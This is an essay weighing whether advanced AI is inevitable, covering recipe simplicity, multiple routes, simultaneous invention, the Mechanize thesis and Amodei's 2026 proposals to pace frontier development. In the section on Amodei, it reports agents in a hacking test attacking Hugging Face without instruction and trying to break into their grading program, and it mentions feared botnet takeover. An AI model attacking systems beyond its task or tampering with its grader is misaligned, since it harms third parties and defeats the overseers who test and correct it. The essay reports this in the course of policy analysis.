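# Is Advanced AI Inevitable Because It Is Easy to Build?

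## What it means for AI to be easy to build, or inevitable

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the formula for building powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and that the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, is "fundamentally untenable". By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks.

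People who expect advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, disagree about whether anyone could prevent or delay it. Some think the method is so simple, and the possible builders so many, that restraint by any one company or country is pointless. Others reply that an easy method doesn't determine when advanced AI will be built, that builders need scarce inputs which governments can control, or that the method is not easy at all. Much of this disagreement comes from the words "easy" and "inevitable", since each covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

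### How developers make a modern model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The parameters start out random. Training finds better values for them in two main stages.

In pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −log *p* is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1%. The program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The network acquires grammar, facts and arithmetic because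 they improve its predictions, without anyone writing them in.

Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after some training on examples of good answers. Developers give the model tasks, such as programming problems, and have it attempt each one many times. An automatic test, a human rater or another model scores each attempt, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

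Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer with access to a strong model can train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

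### Five senses of "easy"

Someone who calls advanced AI easy to build may have any of these in mind:

- A short recipe: an engineer can state the essential method briefly. This is closest to what Amodei wrote, since he adds that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computation.
- Many routes: if one method fails, or a government forbids it, other methods lead to the same capability.
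- Predictable returns on investment: a developer who spends more on compute and data can foresee roughly how much better the model will be, which is what the fitted formulas known as scaling laws describe.
- Cheap imitation: once one developer has succeeded, others can reach the same level for much less, through distillation, published ideas or theft.
- Low total cost: the whole undertaking, including chips, power, staff and failed experiments, is within reach of many organisations.

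A short recipe and a low total cost are the easiest to confuse, but a method that fits on a page can still be very expensive to carry out. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The 70-billion-parameter model then takes about 500 chip-years to pretrain, or 6,000 chips running for a month, which a fair number of firms could manage. A run a hundred times larger, using exactly the same method, takes 50,000 chip-years. To finish it in three months, a developer needs 200,000 chips, which would cost $6 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Renting them for the length of the run would cost far less, but only if somebody had already built the data centre.

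Having several ways to build a technology does not make it cheaper either. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Four routes to a bomb make it hard to prevent one by guarding a single secret, but each route may be ruinously expensive. Predictable returns can also coexist with high cost. A developer may know quite well what the next improvement will be, and that it will cost ten times as much as the last one.

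Cheap imitation differs from the others because it can make restraint either harder or easier. If followers can copy a leader for a small fraction of the original cost, a frontier capability will spread soon after it exists. But followers who depend on a leader's outputs and ideas have less to copy when the leader stops. So we can infer little from cheap imitation about how quickly the same followers could have developed the capability by themselves.

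Knowing a formula also doesn't guarantee a working machine. In *Convergence*, a chapter arguing that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order, Kevin Kelly (2010) recounts Spencer Weart's study of nuclear research during the Second World War. Six isolated teams, three of them American and the others French, German and Soviet, each found the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Four teams treated it as mere theory, two used it in experimental work, and one of those two made a bomb. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that for every 10,000 people who conceive of an invention, perhaps ten get a device to work reliably and one gets the world to adopt it. Hillis meant this as a metaphor, so the ratios should not carry over to AI, where several companies already have working frontier models. The wartime case is firmer evidence against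 assuming that many people will have a product because many know the method.

A short recipe for AI may not produce the system its builders want. Amodei describes training models to follow instructions as closer to "growing" something than to "building" it, with many ways to go wrong. The simplicity he describes is in obtaining capability, not in controlling what a capable system does.

### Three claims inside "inevitable"

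In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, a newcomer named Amy wrote that she was convinced artificial general intelligence or superintelligence was coming but had not seen why it was inevitable. She asked whether people could simply decide not to build it. Her position is coherent, because a person can expect something to happen on present trends and still think that people could prevent it. The word "inevitable" conflates at least three stronger claims.

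Eventual arrival is the claim that someone will build advanced AI at some time if civilisation continues. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general form of this claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. He reasons that general progress in instruments and understanding steadily reduces the effort that neglected projects need, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could fail if a capability is physically possible but too difficult for any length of effort, or if people are able to develop a technology but never do. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. The conjecture gives no date,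 and he allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all.

Fixed timing is the claim that advanced AI will arrive at about the same date whatever any actor does. Almost nobody defends it explicitly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close in *The future of AI is already written*, where they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which works towards automating whole jobs, and it ends with an invitation to engineers who want to speed things up. But they grant that bans and other barriers can "delay the inevitable", so they are claiming that the order and outcome are fixed, not the date.

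Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year lag is short, but nobody was seriously trying to hold the work back during that period, so it doesn't measure how much obstruction would slow development.

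Kelly cites Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 45% of cases, both parties could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70%, within a year. Such a sample is bound to show short gaps, because it excludes inventors who had no close rival. Kelly also cites Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thinks that without Einstein someone else would have found relativity, but at least ten years later. Kelly takes this as confirmation that even the greatest genius is only slightly ahead of schedule. But a government deciding whether to slow AI might be hoping for a delay of just that length.

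"No effective restraint" is the claim that no feasible law, agreement or company decision can stop or substantially slow advanced AI. This claim bears most directly on policy. Amodei makes it when he calls slowing the technology untenable, though he sees room for a "slight moderation".

The history of the picture phone illustrates that a technology can eventually arrive without its timing being fixed. According to *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on Kelly's blog, The Technium, an artist sketched the idea in 1878, the German post office showed working prototypes in 1938, and AT&T demonstrated one at the New York World's Fair in 1964. AT&T then sold a commercial service, which had about 500 subscribers at its peak, and gave up about ten years later. Forty-five years after the fair, Kelly was using Skype on ordinary computers to video chat with his daughter in Shanghai. Someone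 who called the device inevitable in 1964 would have been right that it would arrive, but badly wrong about when it would arrive and who would build it. However, the delay was caused by a lack of demand, so the case is not evidence that deliberate restraint works.

Steam power shows the same thing over a longer period. Heilbroner, whose essay is a classic statement of technological determinism (the view that technology develops by its own logic and human choice changes it little), believed that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, but denied that anyone could predict when. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but the steam-mill came only many centuries later, once people could cast large iron cylinders accurately and there was enough capital to support the related industries. In Heilbroner's account, the order of inventions is fixed, but their dates depend on industry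 and money. People who want to restrain AI through its supply of chips hold a similar position.

Advanced AI could therefore be certain to arrive eventually, and restraint could still work. If a treaty held it back for twenty years before a different country built it, the treaty would have been effective even though the technology arrived. Conversely, a technology might be impossible to forbid and still never arrive, because it is too hard to build. Fixed timing is the strongest of the three claims because it implies both that the technology will arrive and that restraint cannot delay it.

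The Technium also distinguishes two senses in which a technology can be inevitable. The first is that somebody will build one example, which Kelly considers trivial because tinkerers eventually build almost anything. The second is that the technology will come into dominant use. The difference is large for jetpacks but may be much smaller for AI. Software copies easily, so a single success could matter a great deal. On Amodei's definition, the resources used to train a powerful model can afterwards run millions of instances of it.

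### The argument in steps

With the terms apart, the case for inevitability reads as follows. Different writers stress different parts of it.

1. The foundations of advanced AI already exist. This needs evidence. Will present methods reach expert level with more compute and steady refinement, or is some idea missing that nobody knows how to find?
2. Many routes lead on from these foundations, and many builders could take them. This needs evidence too. How many organisations could do the work without a leader to copy, and does AI resemble sciences in which rivals reached the same result within months?
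3. The reward for building it is very large. Amodei puts the money at trillions of dollars a year, and few people on either side dispute the scale. The open question is whether builders and governments will come to see dangers that outweigh the reward.
4. So someone will build it. This is an inference from existing foundations, available builders and a large reward. It gives eventual arrival, provided that at least one willing builder can afford the total cost.
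5. No one can stop everyone. This needs the most evidence. Have people held back technologies of comparable value before, could inspectors detect a forbidden training run, and would companies and governments accept limits in the first place?
6. So restraint changes only who builds it. This is the practical conclusion, and it depends on how long the replacement takes.

The argument is weakest in its last step, from "someone will build it" to "restraint changes only who builds it". The first claim doesn't say when, and the second is true only if the next builder arrives at about the same time as the one who held back. Amodei supplies the missing premise when he writes that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so "nearly as fast". If that means three months later, a company that abstains causes little delay, but if it means eight years later, the company delays the technology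 by eight years. The length of the delay depends on chips, money, skilled people and how much the followers were borrowing from the leader, so it can't be determined from the simplicity of the formula.

"No one can stop everyone" also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading, that no authority could prevent every attempt everywhere, is very plausible. The stronger reading, that nobody can slow the technology, also requires that the builders who escape control be about as capable as those who do not. If the total cost of building advanced AI is high, a rule that bound the ten best-equipped developers but missed a hundred small ones might still delay it by years. If the cost is low or falling quickly, the small developers would be enough to build it.

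Even people who accept the rest can challenge the word "only" in the conclusion. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of Kelly's chapter, holds that if one inventor does not produce the next technology another will, but it also stresses how much the details matter. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented the transistor independently, two months after Bell Labs. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while the United States invested heavily in semiconductors. The transistor would have been invented without Bell Labs, but the industry grew in the country that pursued it. Amodei reasons similarly about AI. He thinks it matters enormously whether democracies or autocracies build advanced AI first, and he wants to use any lead to build more carefully.

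## The view that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei briefly argues that neither companies nor governments could prevent powerful AI from being built. If one company declined to build it, others would do so almost as soon. If every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would continue. Amodei thinks nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because the technology has such economic and military value and because there is no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". He writes that powerful AI probably became inevitable when people invented the transistor, or arguably when they first learned to control fire.

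The remark about fire is hard to take literally, since it would make almost every later technology inevitable too. The argument requires only that several rivals now have the means to follow the formula and that at least one of them will want to, whatever the others do.

Amodei also expects advanced AI soon, which would leave little time to organise restraint. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, and he thinks AI has improved smoothly for a decade while public opinion has swung between excitement and disappointment. By January 2026 AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and he thought models might be building their own successors without human help within one or two years. He grants that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects.

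### Amodei's exception for chips

The slight slowdown that Amodei considers possible depends on democratic governments denying autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them. That would hold those countries back for a few years, and the democracies could use their lead to build more carefully while staying ahead. To manage the race among their own companies, he proposes industry standards and regulation within a common legal framework.

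This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If powerful AI comes from the right combination of data and computation, a country without the computation can't build it, even if its engineers know how. Withholding chips can therefore restrain an unwilling rival, and Amodei thinks it is a good way to do so. In a footnote he calls export controls simple and writes that they "appear to mostly just work". So when he denies that any enforcement mechanism exists, he must mean something narrower. He may mean that nobody can stop a rival completely, or that nobody can restrain the countries that control the chips.

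The second reading fits his complaints better. He reports that policymakers in the United States have largely rejected even chip controls and light regulation, and he blames the trillions of dollars at stake. This political obstacle may be as hard to overcome as a technical one, but opinions can change quickly, and by September 2026 Amodei himself was calling for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. People who call restraint impossible should say whether they mean governments couldn't impose it or won't.

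Early in the January essay, Amodei dismisses the belief that AI must end in disaster as both false and self-fulfilling. The belief that someone will build AI regardless can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose three developers would each prefer that nobody built it, but would rather build it themselves than let a rival get there first. All three can stop if each expects the others to stop, but if each expects the others to continue, all three will continue, and the prediction comes true because they believed it. Amodei would answer that some actors don't have these preferences, since he expects autocracies to keep going even if every democracy stopped. He may be right, but this is a claim about what particular governments want, and the simplicity of the formula isn't evidence for it.

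### Why general methods might be enough

This matters only if the formula works. The best-known argument for expecting it to work is in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In seventy years of AI research, Sutton saw researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped for a while, but then a more general method that could use far more computation overtook their program.

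In chess, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that improve with more of it will win in the long run.

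If he is right, developers can build intelligence without first understanding it, but they need a method that improves with scale and enough computing power to run it. This makes Amodei's short recipe more believable. It also means more developers could build advanced AI, because those who follow don't need rare insights of their own.

But *The Bitter Lesson* compares methods with one another, and the best available method may still fall short of expert-level work, or need a thousand times more computation than anyone can afford. Sutton's examples are also tasks where success is easy to measure, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence, and success in much intellectual work is harder to measure. Supporters of inevitability rarely mention that if general methods win by using more computation, builders depend more on chips than on ideas, and governments can withhold chips much more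 easily.

### Several routes to the same capability

If the present method stalled, people could try others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers several ways to reach an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to the book, lists five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer. Biological cognition means improving the abilities of human brains. According to the guide's summary, having several possible paths makes it more likely that people will reach such an intellect by at least one of them.

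How much several routes to advanced AI raise the chance that at least one succeeds depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of five routes has a 30% chance of succeeding by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all succeed or none does, the chance is only 30%, the same as with one route. Someone who gives equal weight to these two cases should put the chance at about 57%.

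A middle case is probably more realistic. Suppose all the routes need the same input, such as a large supply of advanced chips, and builders have a 50% chance of getting it. If they get it, each route independently has a 60% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 50%, because they all fail without the chips.

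| Assumption | Five routes | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30% each | 83% | 97% |
| Perfectly correlated, 30% each | 30% | 30% |
| Equal weight on those two cases | 57% | 64% |
| Shared input available with 50% chance, then 60% each | 49% | 50% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a supporter of the many-routes argument has to show that at least some routes can succeed when the others fail, not just that there are many routes.

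Several of Bostrom's routes do depend on powerful hardware. Brain emulation needs it, along with detailed scanning and a way to turn the scans into a working model. Simulated evolution, a possible way to find an artificial intelligence by brute search, needs even more. According to the guide's summary, a quick calculation suggests that it will be infeasible for about a century. One participant in the discussion below the guide estimated that even a $500 billion project would fall short by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, but also saw a better than 1% chance that a good theory of evolution would make the search affordable immediately. A treaty restricting advanced chips would obstruct both of these routes, as well as the language models that companies build today.

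Biological cognition and better organisations, the two routes that depend least on chips, lead directly to cleverer people or more capable groups, not to AI. Those people or groups might then build AI faster or decide against it. So the five routes give more support to the claim that some form of superintelligence will arrive than to the claim that advanced AI will.

Experts also disagree about which routes are promising. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was picked by 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the hundred most-cited AI researchers who answered. If the most-cited researchers are right, a 30% chance for that route is far too high, and the 83% figure is too high even if the routes are independent.

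The argument is stronger against narrow bans than against broad ones. If a government banned one type of neural network, researchers would probably switch to another type and lose a modest amount of time. A limit on something every type needs would be much harder to avoid.

### What continued research would eventually produce

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture extends this reasoning from a single capability to all of them. He returned to it in *Superintelligence*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture*. Bostrom compares the set of all basic capabilities that technology could provide to a large box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines which piles rise first and how quickly, but if they keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the whole box.

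The conjecture applies as long as scientific and technological research in general continues, so it would still apply under a ban on AI alone. Other people would go on improving computers, brain scanning and statistics for their own purposes, and their work would make a forbidden AI project easier every year. A ban strict enough in its first decade might therefore be too weak by its fourth. Advocates of a permanent ban would have to keep tightening it or extend it to neighbouring fields that people value for other reasons, which is the most serious difficulty the conjecture raises for them.

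The conjecture can't settle the dispute about AI, though. Bostrom allows for exceptions, capabilities that people could develop but never do, and advocates of a permanent ban hope that AI will be one. Citing the conjecture against them therefore assumes that they will fail. Bostrom also gives a weaker version, that people will obtain most of the important capabilities, which leaves room for AI to be an exception.

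We also can't infer much about dates from the conjecture. Bostrom observes elsewhere in the paper that we may be unable to predict where a traveller will be after one hour and still be confident that she will arrive within five. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone builds advanced AI. The average wait is then 20 years, and the chance that it arrives within 200 years is above 99.9%. If restraint halves the yearly chance, the average wait doubles to 40 years, but the chance of arrival within 200 years is still above 99%. The conjecture is equally consistent with both cases, although people in the second have, on average, twice as long to prepare.

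### A technology tree that people discover

Barnett and colleagues go further than Bostrom by arguing that the order of technologies is also fixed. In their view, each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and these dependencies form a tree that people discover rather than design. Economic incentives push societies along whichever branches are open. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, according to Fortune. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but they also know the evidence on AI progress well.

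Their case about AI in particular rests on competition between tools that help workers and machines that replace them. In their example, someone cleaning a room with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same to be true of virtually every job, so firms that automate fully would outcompete the rest, and countries that refused AI would quickly fall behind.

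Barnett and colleagues address apparent counterexamples by asking whether a substitute was available. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams did nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The researchers accept human cloning as a real exception so far, but they argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of abstaining is weak evidence. This leaves a narrower rule, that people will not forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

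### The record of simultaneous invention

Much of the evidence for such a tree comes from inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such cases are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly concluded that most famous inventions had more than one independent inventor.

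Barnett and colleagues give more examples of inventors reaching the same result at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office.

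These pairs are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. The jet engine also supports Amodei's point about rival states, because engineers in two countries that would soon be at war built the same machine within weeks of each other, apparently without copying.

They are much weaker evidence that a whole society could not abstain, because a list of inventions leaves out whatever nobody invented. If three people could have built some device in 1850 and none did, it would not be among Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases. Their list could look the same whether societies had developed nearly everything within their reach or only a small part of it. To learn how often people forgo feasible technologies, we would need a count of the feasible ones, which nobody has.

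The inventors in these cases also worked in societies that wanted what they were making. American patent law rewarded Bell and Gray for hurrying, and neither Britain nor Germany was trying to suppress the jet engine. Near-simultaneous success under those conditions is weak evidence about what happens when governments oppose a technology together.

Inventors who work separately can still have correlated chances of success because they rely on the same inputs. Hall and Héroult both used published chemistry and large amounts of electricity, which generators had only recently made affordable. These shared inputs help explain why both men succeeded in the same year. Both would have failed without cheap electricity, just as several routes to AI could fail together without chips.

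Isolated civilisations provide a better test because they shared so little. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe, had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency, a concept of zero and a tax bureaucracy. They also list the wheel as something that separate civilisations developed independently. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago objects that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but did not use it for transport. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is not convinced, because people could have used wheelbarrows and handcarts, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

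Even when isolated societies developed the same technology, they did so at very different times. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after Mesopotamia. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mesoamerica acquired the prerequisites later, but then the dates of the prerequisites were not fixed. The comparison is evidence that at least some important technologies eventually arrive, but also that their timing isn't fixed.

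In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk reads the theory more sympathetically, accepting that dates vary but still defending convergence. Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries because the supporting science and industry did not exist. On this view, chance determines how long societies take to adopt a better technology, but they eventually adopt it. The problem is that any delay, however long, is consistent with the theory.

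### Replies to Mechanize, and possible answers

Drago makes the same complaint about Mechanize, that no evidence could count against its thesis. Mechanize can call any technology that people develop inevitable, and can say of any they don't develop that it lacked a decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. He also notes that the thesis narrows over the course of the essay, from technologies in general to those with overwhelming advantages.

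Barnett and colleagues could answer by openly adopting the narrower thesis and stating in advance what would refute it. One possible refutation would be a technology that most governments expected to bring large military or economic gains within a few years, but that every capable government left alone for decades. People would have to judge the expected gains before they knew the outcome. Otherwise, defenders of the thesis could always decide afterwards that the wheel or cloning had not mattered enough.

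Drago also draws the opposite lesson from their energy example. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and renewable energy became competitive only because governments and investors funded it while it was still uneconomic. So a substitute can exist because people chose to develop it. He wants developers to do the same for AI by building powerful systems for narrow problems and tools that make workers more productive. Barnett and colleagues could reply that solar panels replaced coal because they eventually did the same job as cheaply, whereas a tool that needs a human operator will always be limited by that person. Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, admits that he can't guarantee success. Neither side has shown how the two kinds of AI would compete once systems could do most jobs unaided.

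Mechanize is hiring, and he argues that its founders would not need to recruit anyone if full automation were truly inevitable. That doesn't follow, because a person can believe that something will come eventually and still want it sooner. Barnett gave this kind of reason in a discussion under a LessWrong post by Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, writing that faster AI development would bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives.

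But this defence implies that people can partly choose the date. If engineers can bring it forward by joining Mechanize, they can also keep it later by staying away. The effect may be small, since they might join another AI company instead, but a large group of people or a government could have a larger effect. The founders therefore have to show that an earlier date is better, which they can't do by arguing that the outcome is inevitable.

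Kulveit himself objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's ability to act together as fixed. People coordinate badly now, but he thinks the trend is towards more deliberate large-scale action, and a civilisation that could act on shared intentions would be able to choose its path through the technology tree. Barnett and colleagues could answer that this ability would have to improve a great deal before advanced AI arrives. One commenter under the post saw almost no chance of that. Kulveit also accuses the founders of rationalising harmful work. Another commenter replied that they seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company, and in any case their motives have no bearing on whether the thesis is true.

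In the same discussion, a commenter argued that cloning could have produced large numbers of exceptional scientists, which would be an immense advantage, and that delaying superintelligence by even one human generation might be very useful. Barnett and colleagues treat a generation as too short to count against their thesis, but it is a long time for the people who would live through it and for researchers trying to make AI safe.

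Some critics accept the determinism but reject the practical conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller believes that technology largely shapes societies but points out that some water remains in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years, so even an expected outcome can be delayed for a long time. How the outcome comes about also matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, in keller's view, but Canada and Australia gained independence gradually and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Delay can also do harm, and keller expects that campaigns against self-driving cars, for example, will lead to deaths.

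To answer keller, Barnett and colleagues would have to argue that hurrying is safe. Their essay gives this question only a few paragraphs, mostly about abundance and medical cures. Barnett went further in the LessWrong discussion, where he wrote that a violent AI takeover is unlikely and that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk. If he is right about both, there is a serious case for speed, and that case does not depend on advanced AI being inevitable.

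## The views that AI can be slowed or stopped

People who think restraint could work disagree about how much is possible and how much would be wise. Some expect advanced AI to come but think people can change how fast it comes, which kinds come first and who builds them. Others think people can decide not to build it, at least until they know how to control it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing only to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

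### What Amodei withdrew and what he kept

Amodei moved towards supporting slower AI development during 2026. In January he allowed for only a slight slowdown. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the US government to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and he thought stricter rules might be needed later. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly.

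Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

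Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

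This explains why a delay would be more useful now than in 2023, but not why it would be more feasible than it was in January. For that, Amodei relies on a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
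3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The companies need government help partly because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, faced the same obstacle. It describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and stop. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei favours a similar scheme, in which a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further. He also considers limits on the computers used for training and on the use of AI in AI research, but thinks developers could get round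 these more easily.

Amodei answers the objection that "someone else will build it" differently for democratic countries and for China. An agreement would bind other companies in democratic countries, and the evaluators would check that they complied. For China, he still relies on chip controls and measures against theft and unauthorised distillation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years could allow the two countries to negotiate limits later. They could start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and perhaps eventually agree to a speed limit on AI self-improvement.

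Amodei has in effect withdrawn the claim that nobody could slow AI much. He now wants laws to help slow it by one or two years, which is more than a slight moderation. He has kept the claim that nobody can stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He still assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. In January he treated this as a reason to think restraint futile, but now he treats it as a reason to care how each of them builds it.

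Only the first of those reasons concerns whether a pause is feasible. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. If he would, his disagreement with the people who want a halt is about China. Otherwise, it is about how dangerous the technology is, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build it safely.

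The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises the plan for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are in tension, but they are compatible. If American companies slow down by one year and chip controls delay Chinese companies by two, the lead grows by a year. Whether controls would delay them that much is an empirical question that depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones.

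### Five principles and a speed limit

In Part 2 Amodei proposes five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, describes them in detail:

1. Developers assess the risks of a model before its public release, and also when they start training it or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
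2. A government body, or a tester that the government accredits, tests and audits models. The authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risks.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
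5. Safety and security requirements rise with a model's capability, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

American states could add stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The second and fifth principles would allow a regulator to halt a particular training run. Amodei therefore accepts compulsory stops for individual models, though he rejects a general pause.

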